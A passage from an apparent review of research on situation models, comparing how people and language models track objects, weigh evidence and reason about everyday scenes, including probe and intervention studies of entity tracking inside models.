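Two control groups did no planning. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as an earlier participant had, but their task was to press a key when a red dot appeared. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. These groups show how much people remember obstacles because of how they look or because the route passes them. After Ho and colleagues accounted for these effects, value-guided construal still helped to explain what the planners remembered.

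In the last version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them. The theory predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they kept the mouse on each.

Chen and colleagues re-analysed all of these data in 2026 to compare value-guided construal with their Just-in-Time model, in which people add an obstacle only when their imagined route runs into it. They measured fit by the correlation, r, between each theory's predictions and people's responses, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. On the memory test, r was 0.95 for the Just-in-Time model and 0.93 for value-guided construal. This difference is almost no evidence about which theory is right, because their predictions also correlated with each other at 0.95. Chen and colleagues also tuned the Just-in-Time model separately to each measure, which makes a high correlation easier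 to reach.

The mouse task separated the two models more. The Just-in-Time model scored 0.88 against the other model's 0.65 on the initial mazes, and 0.95 against 0.74 on the mazes with distant but important obstacles. The design may favour the Just-in-Time model, though, because people who can't see the obstacles can't pick out the important ones in advance and more or less have to discover them along the way. The result is better evidence about how people search for information than about how they plan when everything is in view.

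### Predicting where a ball will land

Chen and colleagues also tested the theories on a ball that falls through a set of bumpers. In their main experiment, 220 people looked at a still picture and clicked ten times to show where they thought the ball might land, spreading the clicks out if they were unsure. On a third of the trials, the scene then unexpectedly reappeared with one bumper shown in two places, its true position and another a short distance away, and participants had to say which was right.

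People best remembered the bumpers that the ball would probably hit. The Just-in-Time model had a fit of 0.87 and value-guided construal had a fit of 0.82, and the two theories again made very similar predictions. To distinguish between them, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 50 people, using scenes on which the theories disagree. Some scenes had a bumper that the ball always hits without changing where it lands, and others had a bumper that the ball hits only half the time but that changes where it lands.

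People remembered the bumper that did not affect the answer better than the one that did. They seem to have represented what they imagined happening, whether or not it was relevant.

| Measure | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: memory for obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Maze: obstacles uncovered, initial mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Maze: obstacles uncovered, mazes with distant obstacles | 0.95 | 0.74 |
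| Ball: memory for bumpers | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Ball: memory, scenes where the theories disagree | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the table. The negative correlation means that value-guided construal predicted roughly the opposite of the observed pattern, and Chen and colleagues did not retune either model for these scenes. But Ho and colleagues had developed their theory for planning, so Chen and colleagues had to decide what counted as value in a prediction task. In this experiment they counted only the bucket. Someone who also cared about the ball's path would have had a reason to represent a bumper that changes it.

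A control experiment with 100 people tested whether people remembered these bumpers just because their eyes landed on them. Some bumpers were solid, and others let the ball pass through, like paint on the wall. People remembered the solid ones better overall, with a clear difference for bumpers early in the ball's path and none for those it reached late. Another 100 people saw scenes with teleporters, which send the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the two leaves the picture almost unchanged but sends the ball a different way. People chose the correct position for 69% of the objects the ball would hit but did no better than chance on those it would miss, so memory depended on the imagined motion as well as on the picture.

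### What people learn when they learn to predict

Participants in these tasks already knew how walls and falling balls behave. In *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people had to learn how a small system worked and then answer a question they had not prepared for.

In the first of three experiments, a machine lit up for some objects. The objects were black or white cubes and cylinders. For some participants only the shape mattered, and for others only the colour. After 16 rounds of guessing, most had learned the rule. They then had to pick the object they had just seen from four pictures. About 45% got it right, and about 30% picked one that matched only on the feature that mattered. A separate group had only two rounds, too few for most of them to learn the rule. They remembered the last object better, and only 15% made this error.

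So practice made people better at the task and worse at remembering what they had just seen. The evidence has two weaknesses. In one of the two 16-round groups, errors that fitted the rule did not significantly outnumber errors that broke it. Participants may also have confused the last object with one from an earlier round.

In the second experiment, 359 people predicted whether a cube sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. The cube could stop in one of four places, two on each side of the line. Later they had to say exactly where each cube would stop. When a cube would stop next to the line and people chose a neighbouring place instead, they stayed on the correct side about 90% of the time. For another group, Shin and colleagues moved the line one place further along. With nearly the same videos, people now confused the second place with the third more often than with the first,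 so the goal had changed which details they kept.

Participants might have done all of this without a situation model, by learning a habit such as answering yes to red cubes. In the third experiment, with 239 people, Shin and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the videos and showing only where each cube started and stopped. For about half of the participants, the cube ended up beyond the low end of the ramp, as if it had slid down. For the rest, the ramp faced the other way, so the cube would have had to go up and over it. After both groups had learned equally well which cubes would cross the line, the researchers turned the ramp around.

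The two groups carried their rule over in different ways, which should not have happened if people had learned only which features go with which outcomes. Of the 120 people who had seen the normal ramp, 95 consistently predicted that cubes would slide down whichever way the ramp faced. Of the 119 who had seen the backward ramp, 45 answered as if ramps push cubes upwards, 27 as if someone was pushing the cubes towards the finish line, and 7 as if the cubes were sliding. People had apparently come up with different explanations of the same pictures and based their predictions on those explanations.

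Shin and colleagues compared a causal model, which chooses between these three explanations, with a model that uses only features. Overall, the two models fitted about equally well (correlations of 0.97 and 0.96), although the causal model had 7 adjustable parameters and the feature model 16. The feature model did not reproduce the difference between the groups, which is stronger evidence for the causal model. However, the researchers supplied the three explanations themselves, and 40 of the people who had seen the backward ramp fitted none of them. When participants explained their choices, 23% of the answers mentioned a mechanism such as friction or launching, and another 23% indicated a guess.

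### Good-enough comprehension

In the experiments so far, people mostly left out details that their task didn't require, but in others they got wrong what the question was about.

Most readers of the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" at first take Anna to be dressing the baby, and have to revise this when they reach "played". Yet many go on to say both that the baby played in the crib and that Anna dressed the baby. Christianson and colleagues (2001) found that part of the mistaken reading can persist alongside part of the correct one. They used verbs like "dress", which without an object mean doing it to oneself, so on the correct reading Anna dressed herself. They chose these verbs to rule out the possibility that readers were just inferring that someone who is dressing near a baby is probably dressing the baby.

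This is a failure to update, because people keep the conclusion after the reason for it is gone. In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) used such errors to argue that the meaning people take from a sentence often doesn't reflect its true content. They also cited misreadings of passive sentences, such as when some people read "The dog was bitten by the man" and report that the dog did the biting. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare this kind of reading to the fast rules of thumb that people use to make decisions.

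*Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) suggests that readers represent a word's meaning in more detail when the sentence puts the focus on it. In its two experiments, people read a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed.

The evidence on persistent misreadings is mixed. In a 2022 study of Czech speakers, Jan Chromý found that misleading sentences also led to more wrong answers about things that no reading of the sentence suggested. Some apparent misreadings may therefore occur because the sentences are hard, rather than because people failed to discard their first interpretation.

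People also overlook false premises. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The substitute has to resemble Noah, because people notice the error at once if the question names Nixon. People also often miss the problem when asked where to bury the survivors of a plane crash on a border. They notice it more often when the crash involves a bicycle, which doesn't bring mass burial to mind. In both cases people have the knowledge they need but don't use it, because the question closely fits a familiar pattern.

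In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, which concerns the stored world model. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in writing, step by step, how one works. People lowered their ratings after trying. The drop was much smaller for procedures and film plots, so people overrate their knowledge of mechanisms in particular. Someone who uses such knowledge to build a situation model of a blocked toilet may leave out the part that matters without noticing.

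Human situation models often lack detail, and they sometimes retain parts of an earlier interpretation. But people can have a situation model and still answer wrongly. A reader who thinks that Anna dressed the baby, for example, may have a detailed and coherent model of the wrong scene. The Moses question is harder to reconcile with careful model-building, because people can answer "two" from memory without thinking about who was on board. Both kinds of error suggest that people check their understanding against what they know only as far as the task seems to require.

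### What memory and attention can establish

Memory tests and mouse movements are good at showing which items a person represented, but less good at showing in what form. A person who remembers a wall on the left of a maze might have stored a picture of it, a sentence about it, or only a warning not to go left, and could pick the right wall in a test with any of these. Uncovering an obstacle with the mouse shows even less, since a person may look at something and then ignore it.

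Memory tests also come after the event, so people could work out the answer at that point instead of remembering it. Chen and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which people remember only where they predicted the ball would land and choose the bumper position that would send it there. It fitted people's memory in the main ball experiment much less well than the Just-in-Time model did, with a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.87, but people might reconstruct a scene in many other ways.

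Zwaan and Radvansky describe a 1992 experiment by Glenberg and William Langston in which different forms of situation model would lead to different behaviour. People read about a four-step procedure whose middle two steps had to happen at the same time, though the text could only describe them one after the other. When pictures showed the two steps happening together, readers linked both equally strongly to the first step and to the last. When pictures showed them one after the other, readers linked one more strongly to the first step and the other more strongly to the last, as in the text. Readers therefore arranged the same steps differently in memory depending on the pictures.

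The reversed ramp works in a similar way. Both groups had seen the same cubes stop in the same places, so a test of where the cubes had stopped could not have told them apart, and their answers to it were strikingly similar. The groups differed only when they had to predict what would happen on a ramp that faced the other way.

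## People and language models tested on the same material

The reversed ramp example suggests that researchers can compare people with language models by giving both the same material and then asking about something it doesn't state. They can score the answers by counting how many are correct or by measuring how closely the model's answers match people's. Because people make mistakes, a model that avoids those mistakes will get more answers right but match people less closely.

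### The Model Olympics

The canoe race comes from a set of sports stories that Wong and colleagues call the Model Olympics. They used the stories to test whether their system, which writes a small probabilistic program for each story, predicts people's judgments better than the language model inside it does alone.

In one tug-of-war story, Peyton pulls in three matches, each with a different partner, and loses all three. Each partner wins the two matches in which Peyton is on the other side. These results strongly suggest that Peyton is weak, though this is not stated in the story. Participants then answered the eight linked questions, such as where Peyton would rank for strength among 100 random athletes, how much effort Peyton had put into the second match, and who would win a new match and by how much. They answered each question by clicking five times on a slider, and could spread out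 their clicks if they were unsure.

The stories used 16 patterns of results. Twelve came from the older tug-of-war research, and four new ones included a fluke win or loss. The three experiments left progressively more for the reader to work out.

| Experiment | What the text supplies | Judges | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The variables and how they produce the result | 78 | 18, in three sports |
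| 2 | The main variables, with few details | 80 | 18, in three sports |
| 3 | As in the second, plus a new fact from a stranger | 20 | 9, in tug-of-war and canoe racing |

The strangers were the 20 participants who invented sports commentary. They wrote 81 comments, of which Wong and colleagues kept nine.

The researchers tested four methods: the program-writing system, a program they had written by hand for each sport, the language model Llama-3.1-70B answering directly, and the same model writing a chain of thought first. They left the handwritten program out of the third experiment because it had no variable for an energy drink.

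Wong and colleagues compared each system's answers with people's on two measures. R² measures how close the average answers are to a linear relationship, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect one. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of clicks. If the clicks were piles of sand along the slider, it would be the amount of sand you would have to move to turn one set of piles into the other, multiplied by how far you would have to move it. The researchers also split the participants randomly into two halves and compared the halves with each other to see how good a fit they could expect.

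By both measures, the program-writing system generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In many cases, people's answers were closer to those of the programs, whether written by a person or the system, than to those of the language model alone. This difference remained even when chain of thought let the language model spell out the situation in words before it answered.

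The gap was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, perhaps because, as Wong and colleagues suggest, only the tug-of-war problems had been published before. In the biathlon, the language model fit people's answers about as well as the programs did. The researchers' tentative explanation is that the model had more information about the sport than the participants did, and that this shaped both its direct answers and its programs. They proposed this after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested separately.

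### New facts and surprising results

The gap was widest in the third experiment, where each story contained a new fact. Like the fact about Elaine's shoulder, each new fact should change some of the eight answers and leave the others alone. A program that contains the right connection automatically changes only the affected answers, but a language model's direct answers may not be consistent with each other.

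Wong and colleagues suggest this kind of coherence as one possible reason for the better fit. Another is that writing a program forces the system to rely more on causes than on the wording of the story. The experiments don't show which is right. Although the researchers designed the eight questions to reveal coherence, they compared the answers with those of people one question at a time and did not measure how well each reasoner's answers fitted together.

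The third experiment is also the smallest, and some of its details favoured the program-writing system. The researchers kept only single-sentence comments about a single athlete, which are easier to turn into a variable than a change in the weather, for example. The system also had the example of code for "before" and "after". In all three experiments, its prompts included worked examples from other sports, whereas the language model on its own got the participants' instructions and the story. Some of the gap between the two may come from this extra help.

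The language model failed most clearly on surprising results. In one canoe story, athlete A's team usually beats teams that include athlete C, but loses once. People judged C to be weaker than average. The language model, with or without chain of thought, rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would beat A's in a new race.

One upset should count for less than this. Suppose the better of two canoeists wins four races out of five, and you start with no idea whether A or C is better. Each win for A multiplies the odds that A is better by four, so after three wins they are 64 to 1. A loss then divides them by four, to 16 to 1, which still leaves a 94% probability that A is better. If A might not have tried hard in that race, the loss counts for even less.

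The language model therefore differed both from people and from the answer the evidence supports. Wong and colleagues call their analysis of these errors tentative because they found the pattern by looking through examples and did not count how often it occurred.

The program-writing system also differed from people. Its predictions were smoother and more uncertain than people's clicks, which often formed sharp clusters. It gave nearly the same answers in the first two experiments, while people's answers shifted more, especially for canoe racing, where they seem to have had their own ideas about how strength and effort combine. The human data were noisy, with wide margins of error even when the researchers compared people with other people.

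A more serious limit is that all of these results come from one language model from 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave people and four language models problems in which two causes share an effect, like weakness and a broken oar in Fay's race. The models' inferences varied widely in quality, and GPT-3.5's were often nonsensical. Wong and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They expect such models to do better on their own but also to write better programs, so the gap could shrink or persist.

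### Following objects through a story

Language models do much better at entity tracking, or following where things are and what state they are in as a text changes them. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested this with short stories about someone tidying a room. In one of the harder stories, Anna puts a postcard in a box. She then moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch in the box. The task is to say where the postcard is.

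The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond. They were right 75.3% of the time when they named the place themselves and 79.3% when they chose between two options. These averages leave out people who scored below 50% on a task, so they may somewhat overstate how accurate people are.

Accuracy fell as the stories became more complicated. When people named the place themselves, it fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects in three places. More complicated stories are also longer, so the researchers varied whether the question concerned an object from early or late in the story. The object's position made no significant difference, but complexity still did. People apparently struggled with how much they had to keep track of rather than how long ago the object came up.

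Two language models with about 70 billion weights, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, had near-perfect scores at every level. The researchers also gave the models a fifth level, with four objects and four places, which they had not given to people because the fourth was already demanding.

These results could have come from associations between words, since keys are often kept in drawers. To test this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard" and with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. The models gave the altered stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original. A model can't follow happiness from a bag to a box by relying on what it has read about where things are usually kept.

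Smaller models also did well. A Pythia model with only 410 million weights matched human accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two possible continuations. In the correct one, the character picks up the object from where it really is, and in the wrong one, from somewhere else. But in some of the published examples, the wrong continuation names a place the story hasn't mentioned. A model could give it a lower probability simply by favouring words that have already appeared. Inventing new names for the objects doesn't rule this out, because the places keep their ordinary names. The evidence for the 70-billion-weight models is stronger, since they also did well when they had to name the place themselves.

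The results depended heavily on the form of the question. Among the OLMo 2 models, extra training in following instructions raised accuracy on open questions by as much as 52.4 percentage points but didn't raise it on the comparison of continuations, where the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A model may therefore keep track of an object and still fail to say where it is when asked.

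### Why tracking and weighing evidence come apart

Llama 3.3, which rarely lost track of an object, has the same number of parameters as the version of Llama whose answers depended more on one upset than on a run of victories. Model size therefore can't explain why their results differ, but the difference in tasks can at least partly explain it.

In a tidying story, the text states where each object goes, and each new location replaces the old one. People find this hard because they have to remember several objects at once. A language model has every sentence in its context window, so it only needs to find the last move of the right object. In the canoe race, no sentence states how strong anyone is. The answer depends on all the results together, what you expected beforehand, and the other explanations you can think of. A new result should adjust your earlier conclusion, not replace it.

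A reasoner that answers from the latest relevant sentence alone would therefore do very well at tracking and badly at weighing evidence. It would put the postcard in the right box, but would also conclude from one defeat that A is the weaker canoeist. This is a conjecture, because neither study gave both tasks to the same people and models.

The scores also differ, because Drożdż and Heilbron counted correct answers and Wong and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers matched people's. Perfect memory helps a model on the first measure but can hurt it on the second by making it more accurate than the participants. The surprising results therefore matter more than the overall fit, because the language model's answers on those were both unlike people's and poorly supported.

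### Who put the wine in the garage?

Tracking an object's location doesn't guarantee a coherent picture of the people around it. Rivière and colleagues examined this by testing language models at many checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. They did not test people, but their stories follow a standard task psychologists use with children. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, with or without his knowledge. The model must complete a sentence about where David thinks the wine is or where he goes to get it.

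Only large models trained on a lot of text succeeded. The Pythia models performed at chance at every size, although some had tracked objects well in the tidying stories. They were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models. Of the OLMo 2 models, only the two with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, and only late in the first stage of training.

When David had a false belief, these two models did better than chance if the sentence contained "thinks", but worse than chance if it only said that he went to get the wine. Late in training, the larger one also suddenly became less accurate when David knew about the move and the sentence contained "thinks". The word seems to have pushed the model towards the original location whether or not David knew about the move, which is the right answer only when he didn't.

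Later training stages made the larger model much better at handling false beliefs in sentences without "thinks", but it remained too sensitive to the word. A developer who tested only false beliefs with "thinks" would have seen good scores and missed the problem.

The same model also made errors on questions about plain facts. It could usually identify the object's first and last locations and who had moved it, but it could not reliably identify who had put it in the first location, and tended to name the character who had moved it later. Yet it could often predict where the first character would think the object was. A person would normally work this out from knowing that David put the wine in the garage and didn't see Marta move it, so the model must have reached some of its correct answers in another way.

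### Right answers for the wrong reason

On any test with a single correct answer, it is possible to answer correctly for the wrong reason. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, gave people and language models questions about everyday situations and found that the models sometimes did this. In other cases the models relied on a wrong picture of the situation and made what looked like catastrophic mistakes, often similar to those people make.

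In their larger follow-up, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on pairs of stories that differ by a word or two. In one version of a story, soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. Both people and models say the soup gets warmer. In the other version the soup is on the table, so it should get colder, but people and models often still choose "warmer". A correct answer to the first version doesn't show that they have a model of the kitchen, because an association between stoves and heat would produce the same answer.

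Some details of the story made a large difference to people's answers. When the story put coffee on the table, 79% of people said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. People were also more accurate about directions when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting, although turning around doesn't change whether either one is north of you. The models showed many of the same patterns. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, the results of a small model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with people's at 0.89.

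Inattention doesn't fully explain the human errors, because in a second group of 70, people who got a question wrong were considerably more likely to get it wrong when they saw it again. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and language models. As evidence, they report that switching off parts of gemma-4-12b that respond to the particular objects in a story made its answers less like people's, whereas switching off parts that respond to abstract relations had much less effect.

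The stew result could also come from people building a situation model of the wrong scene. Listeners usually assume that a speaker mentions a stove for a reason, so someone who hears about stew, a table and a stove may picture a person cooking dinner who is about to put the pot on the heat. Coffee suggests a cup, which people don't put on a stove. A person who builds a situation model from what they know about stew and coffee could therefore answer two stories with the same structure differently. But the story says that the stew is on the table, and nearly everyone answered as if that didn't matter.

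This study also includes two reasoning models, which the Model Olympics lacked. People scored 71%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Both models matched people's answers less closely than some weaker models did, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. The model that matched people's answers most closely, gemma-4-12b, scored 61%.

This would make a reasoning model's results in the Model Olympics harder to interpret. If its answers matched people's poorly, the model might be weighing evidence badly, or it might be weighing it better than people do. Comparing its answers with those of the hand-written programs, as well as with people's, would help to tell which. High accuracy in the kitchen stories also doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 reach their answers. Studdiford and Lupyan could not look inside the models, and think the models may simply have learned better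 patterns.

### Writing the situation out

If language models fail because they lose track of the situation, having them write it down might help. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Injecting Context via Situation Working Memory for Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, with a method they call SituW. It uses the five dimensions from Zwaan and Radvansky's account of reading. The language model first extracts the time, place and people involved, then uses these to infer causes and intentions. It turns the results into sentences, adds them to the original text and reasons from the longer version.

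The first test was much like the one about turtles on a log. If a girl is given a pedicure at the chiropodist's, it is probably given by the chiropodist, so the sentences with "at the chiropodist's" and "by the chiropodist" describe the same event. But if her handbag is stolen at the chiropodist's, the chiropodist is probably not the thief. When asked which pair of sentences people are likely to confuse, eleven graduate students were right 89% of the time, and the language models did much worse. Writing out the situation first raised GPT-3.5's score by 20.8 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 8.3. But the test is very small, and these gains are what five and two extra correct answers out of 24 would produce.

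The main evidence comes from three sets of logic problems. With GPT-4o-mini, SituW did better than ordinary chain of thought on all three.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Symbolic method | SituW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 72.6% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| ProofWriter | 44.2% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| FOLIO | 64.2% | 65.7% | 72.1% |

SituW also makes the model read about 15 times as many tokens as chain of thought does and write more than twice as many, which may account for part of its advantage. The symbolic method in the table, which translates each problem into logical notation and reasons in it, is a fairer comparison because it uses about as many tokens as SituW. Against this method, SituW's lead on ProofWriter shrinks from 20 points to about 2, while its leads on the other two are about 11 and 6. With the older GPT-3.5, chain of thought beat SituW on FOLIO, by 57% to 53%.

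It is also unclear which parts of the written situation help. Accuracy was 54.4% with only time, place and people. Adding either causes or intentions changed it by less than one percentage point, but adding both raised it to 64.8%. Kim and colleagues think that causes and intentions support each other. This is plausible for one of their examples, a story about why squirrels drink tree sap, but less obvious for chains of abstract rules, which may involve no intentions to record.

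For the remaining wrong answers, Kim and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the written situation was correct. It judged the situation correct in 74% of these cases for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the models had usually recorded the situation properly and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Wong and colleagues suspect a similar split in the Model Olympics, with language models better at retrieving relevant knowledge than at combining it. Their system uses a general algorithm to combine the knowledge, whereas in SituW the language model does both. Writing the situation out should therefore help most when a model would otherwise overlook a fact, and less when it has all the facts but gives one of them too much weight. Kim and colleagues tested only older models, and a reasoning model that already writes at length before answering may benefit less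 from writing the situation out.

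## What probes and interventions find inside language models

A language model that correctly answers a question about a kitchen might have a situation model of the kitchen, or it might have learned patterns that happen to give the same answer. Researchers who have the language model's weights can look for the difference in its internal activity with two main tools, probes and interventions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Suppose you feed a language model thousands of stories about races, and in half of them a rower is injured. For each story, you record the activity at the last token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. You choose a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum is high when the rower is injured and low when she isn't. If the same weights also work on stories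 you held back, the activity contains the information in a form that a simple calculation can recover.

An intervention is a change that researchers make to a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as predicted. For example, they could give the network a story about a healthy rower, alter the activity until the probe reads "injured", and let the network continue the story. If the network now predicts that she will lose, it uses the information that the probe detects.

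A probe alone can't show that a network uses the information the probe detects. A mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its sound, but the engine doesn't use the sound for anything. Similarly, a network's activity may contain traces of the word "injured" that have no effect on its answer.

Interventions can also mislead. A large enough change disrupts any network, so careful researchers compare their change with one of the same size in a random direction. A change with no effect is hard to interpret, because later layers can sometimes use a copy elsewhere in the network to restore the missing information.

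### The first claims and a correction

In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas reported that probes could read the states of things in a text from a language model's activity. This matters most for states that the text never mentions, such as a box being empty after someone takes out the only key in it. But in 2023, as Drożdż and Heilbron recount, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases, such as a box that nobody touches, whose first description is still correct at the end. Kim and Schuster devised a harder test with boxes and objects, and models trained only on ordinary text failed it, even with 175 billion weights. GPT-3.5, whose training had included a lot of computer code, was the first to show some success.

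A stronger early result came from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, and probes could then read the positions of the discs from the network's activity. Its predictions followed this internal board even for positions that no legal game can reach. It can't have memorised those positions, so this is good evidence that it used the internal board. However, the network was trained on a single game with fixed rules, whereas a language model has to handle whatever situation its text describes.

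### Seven boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a representation in ordinary language models, using a version of the box test. In their example, Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 holds a peach, Box 2 holds a clock and a jar, and Boxes 3 to 6 hold one object each. Then a watch is put into Box 1, the jar is removed from Box 2, and the apple is moved from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

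A reader who updated a situation model after every sentence would know the contents of all seven boxes before the question came. To test whether a language model does the same, Tang and colleagues probed its activity at the final word, "the", just before it answered. They mainly used CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion weights and extra training on code.

One set of probes predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question was about. These probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes could also identify which objects the text had mentioned. The activity at the final word therefore encoded which objects were in the scene, but it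 reliably encoded their locations only for the box in question.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates the probes' accuracy. Most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a probe that always answered "not in this box" would also be right most of the time. When a probe did place an object in the queried box, it was correct only 57% of the time. At the box number in the question, two words earlier, the figure was 9%, so the model does seem to combine the information within those last two words.

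Tang and colleagues also found that probes could read the box's old and new contents best at about the same layers. If the model worked through the changes one at a time in successive layers, early layers should contain the original contents and later layers the updated contents. The model seems instead to gather everything relevant in parallel. It can wait to do this because the whole text remains in its context window.

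CodeLlama-13B is bad at the task, which weakens this evidence. Excluding cases where the right answer was an empty box, it named the exact contents less than 30% of the time after a series of changes. Tang and colleagues therefore restricted several experiments to cases where at least the first object it named was correct. They found the same pattern of probe results in Llama-3.1-70B, which does considerably better at the task. However, they gave it no worked examples, and it does much better with two.

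### Adding and removing an object

Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that the model uses to add an object. Attention heads are the parts of a network that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the watch in Box 1, these heads work roughly as follows.

1. At the "1" in the sentence about the watch, some heads record where the watch comes in the order of the text.
2. At the "1" in the question, other heads copy this position from the earlier "1".
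3. At the final "the", a third group copies the position from the question.
4. In later layers, a last group finds the object at that position and makes its name more probable.

An intervention by Tang and colleagues confirmed that the heads pass on an object's position in the list, not the object itself. In one text, the apple in Box 1 came first and the jade in Box 2 came second. In another, the object in Box 1 came second. When the researchers copied activity at the final word from that text into the first one, the model tended to answer "jade", the second object in the first text, although the question was still about Box 1.

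The model handles the removal of an object differently. In the sentence that describes the removal, it attaches what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag to the object's name, and the tag later makes that name less likely as an answer. Probes could read the tag both at the object's name and at the number of the box. When the researchers erased the tag at the name, the model again listed the removed object. Erasing it at the number changed nothing, so the model doesn't use the tag there, even though a probe can read it.

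It also means that the relevant tag records that the jar is gone, but not that it left Box 2. In the original test this makes no difference, because no object is in two boxes. Tang and colleagues realised that it should cause errors in three kinds of text missing from the test, and wrote 300 examples of each.

| What the text does | CodeLlama-13B: wrongly omits the object | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: wrongly omits the object | Repaired |
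|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removes a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also holds a pill, then asks about Box 3 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removes a peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The "repaired" columns give the share of these errors that disappeared when the researchers erased the tag at the best single layer. The repair worked worst on CodeLlama when the peach came back, probably because the model also has to put the two events in the right order. Llama-3.1-70B made only a handful of these errors, so its 50% is weak evidence.

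The case with the two pills is the most convincing because there is nothing odd about two boxes that each hold a pill. By contrast, if a text tells you to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain one, you might suppose that the writer got the number wrong and leave the hat out of Box 3 for that reason.

### Construction on demand, or retrieval?

These results could mean that the language model builds a small situation model of Box 1 when the question arrives, much as you built a model of the canoe race when your friend asked about a partner. They could also mean that it has no model of the boxes, and only finds the sentences that mention Box 1 and copies out the objects in them, skipping those with a tag. The four tests for a situation model partly distinguish between these readings.

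- **Assembly for the occasion.** A model that constructs Box 1 on demand passes, since a different setting would lead it to build something different. Pure retrieval fails, because the same matching procedure runs whatever the text describes.
- **Selection.** Both pass. A search for "Box 1" leaves out the other boxes just as a small model would, so selective answers are weak evidence by themselves.
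- **Local change.** A model of Box 3 would keep its pill when someone takes the other pill from Box 0. Retrieval with a global tag loses both pills.
- **Unforeseen questions.** With construction on demand, the model could build again for each new question, although its answers would agree only if it built correctly every time. Retrieval can answer when the right word stands next to the right number, but it has no way to work out which box holds the most objects.

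CodeLlama-13B fails the test of local change more often than it passes. The information it transfers to the final word is also a position in a list, which is a fact about the text, not the boxes, so retrieval describes this model better. Llama-3.1-70B is harder to classify. It lost the second pill in about a quarter of cases, but it almost always handled the returning peach, which it could not have done if a tag simply suppressed the word "peach".

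The late timing does not itself count against a situation model, because in the Just-in-Time account of human planning, people also leave an object out until they need it. The result also doesn't show that networks can't update step by step. Tang and colleagues point out that other researchers have found small networks that combine changes layer by layer after special training on sequences of reorderings. In the box texts, every sentence names the object it moves, so keeping a running account may be of little use to a model.

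### Street maps and planetary orbits

The box experiments examine what a network's activity contains, but researchers can also examine its outputs and test whether a single consistent world could have produced them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual measure, how often the next prediction is legal, is far too easy to do well on.

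They illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a board of seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has space left. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer sequences. Let L(q) be the set of all move sequences that are legal from a state q. Two routes to the same state share the same L(q), so they must allow exactly the same continuations. Two routes to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though it may be long. If a network has learned the world, its outputs should follow both rules.

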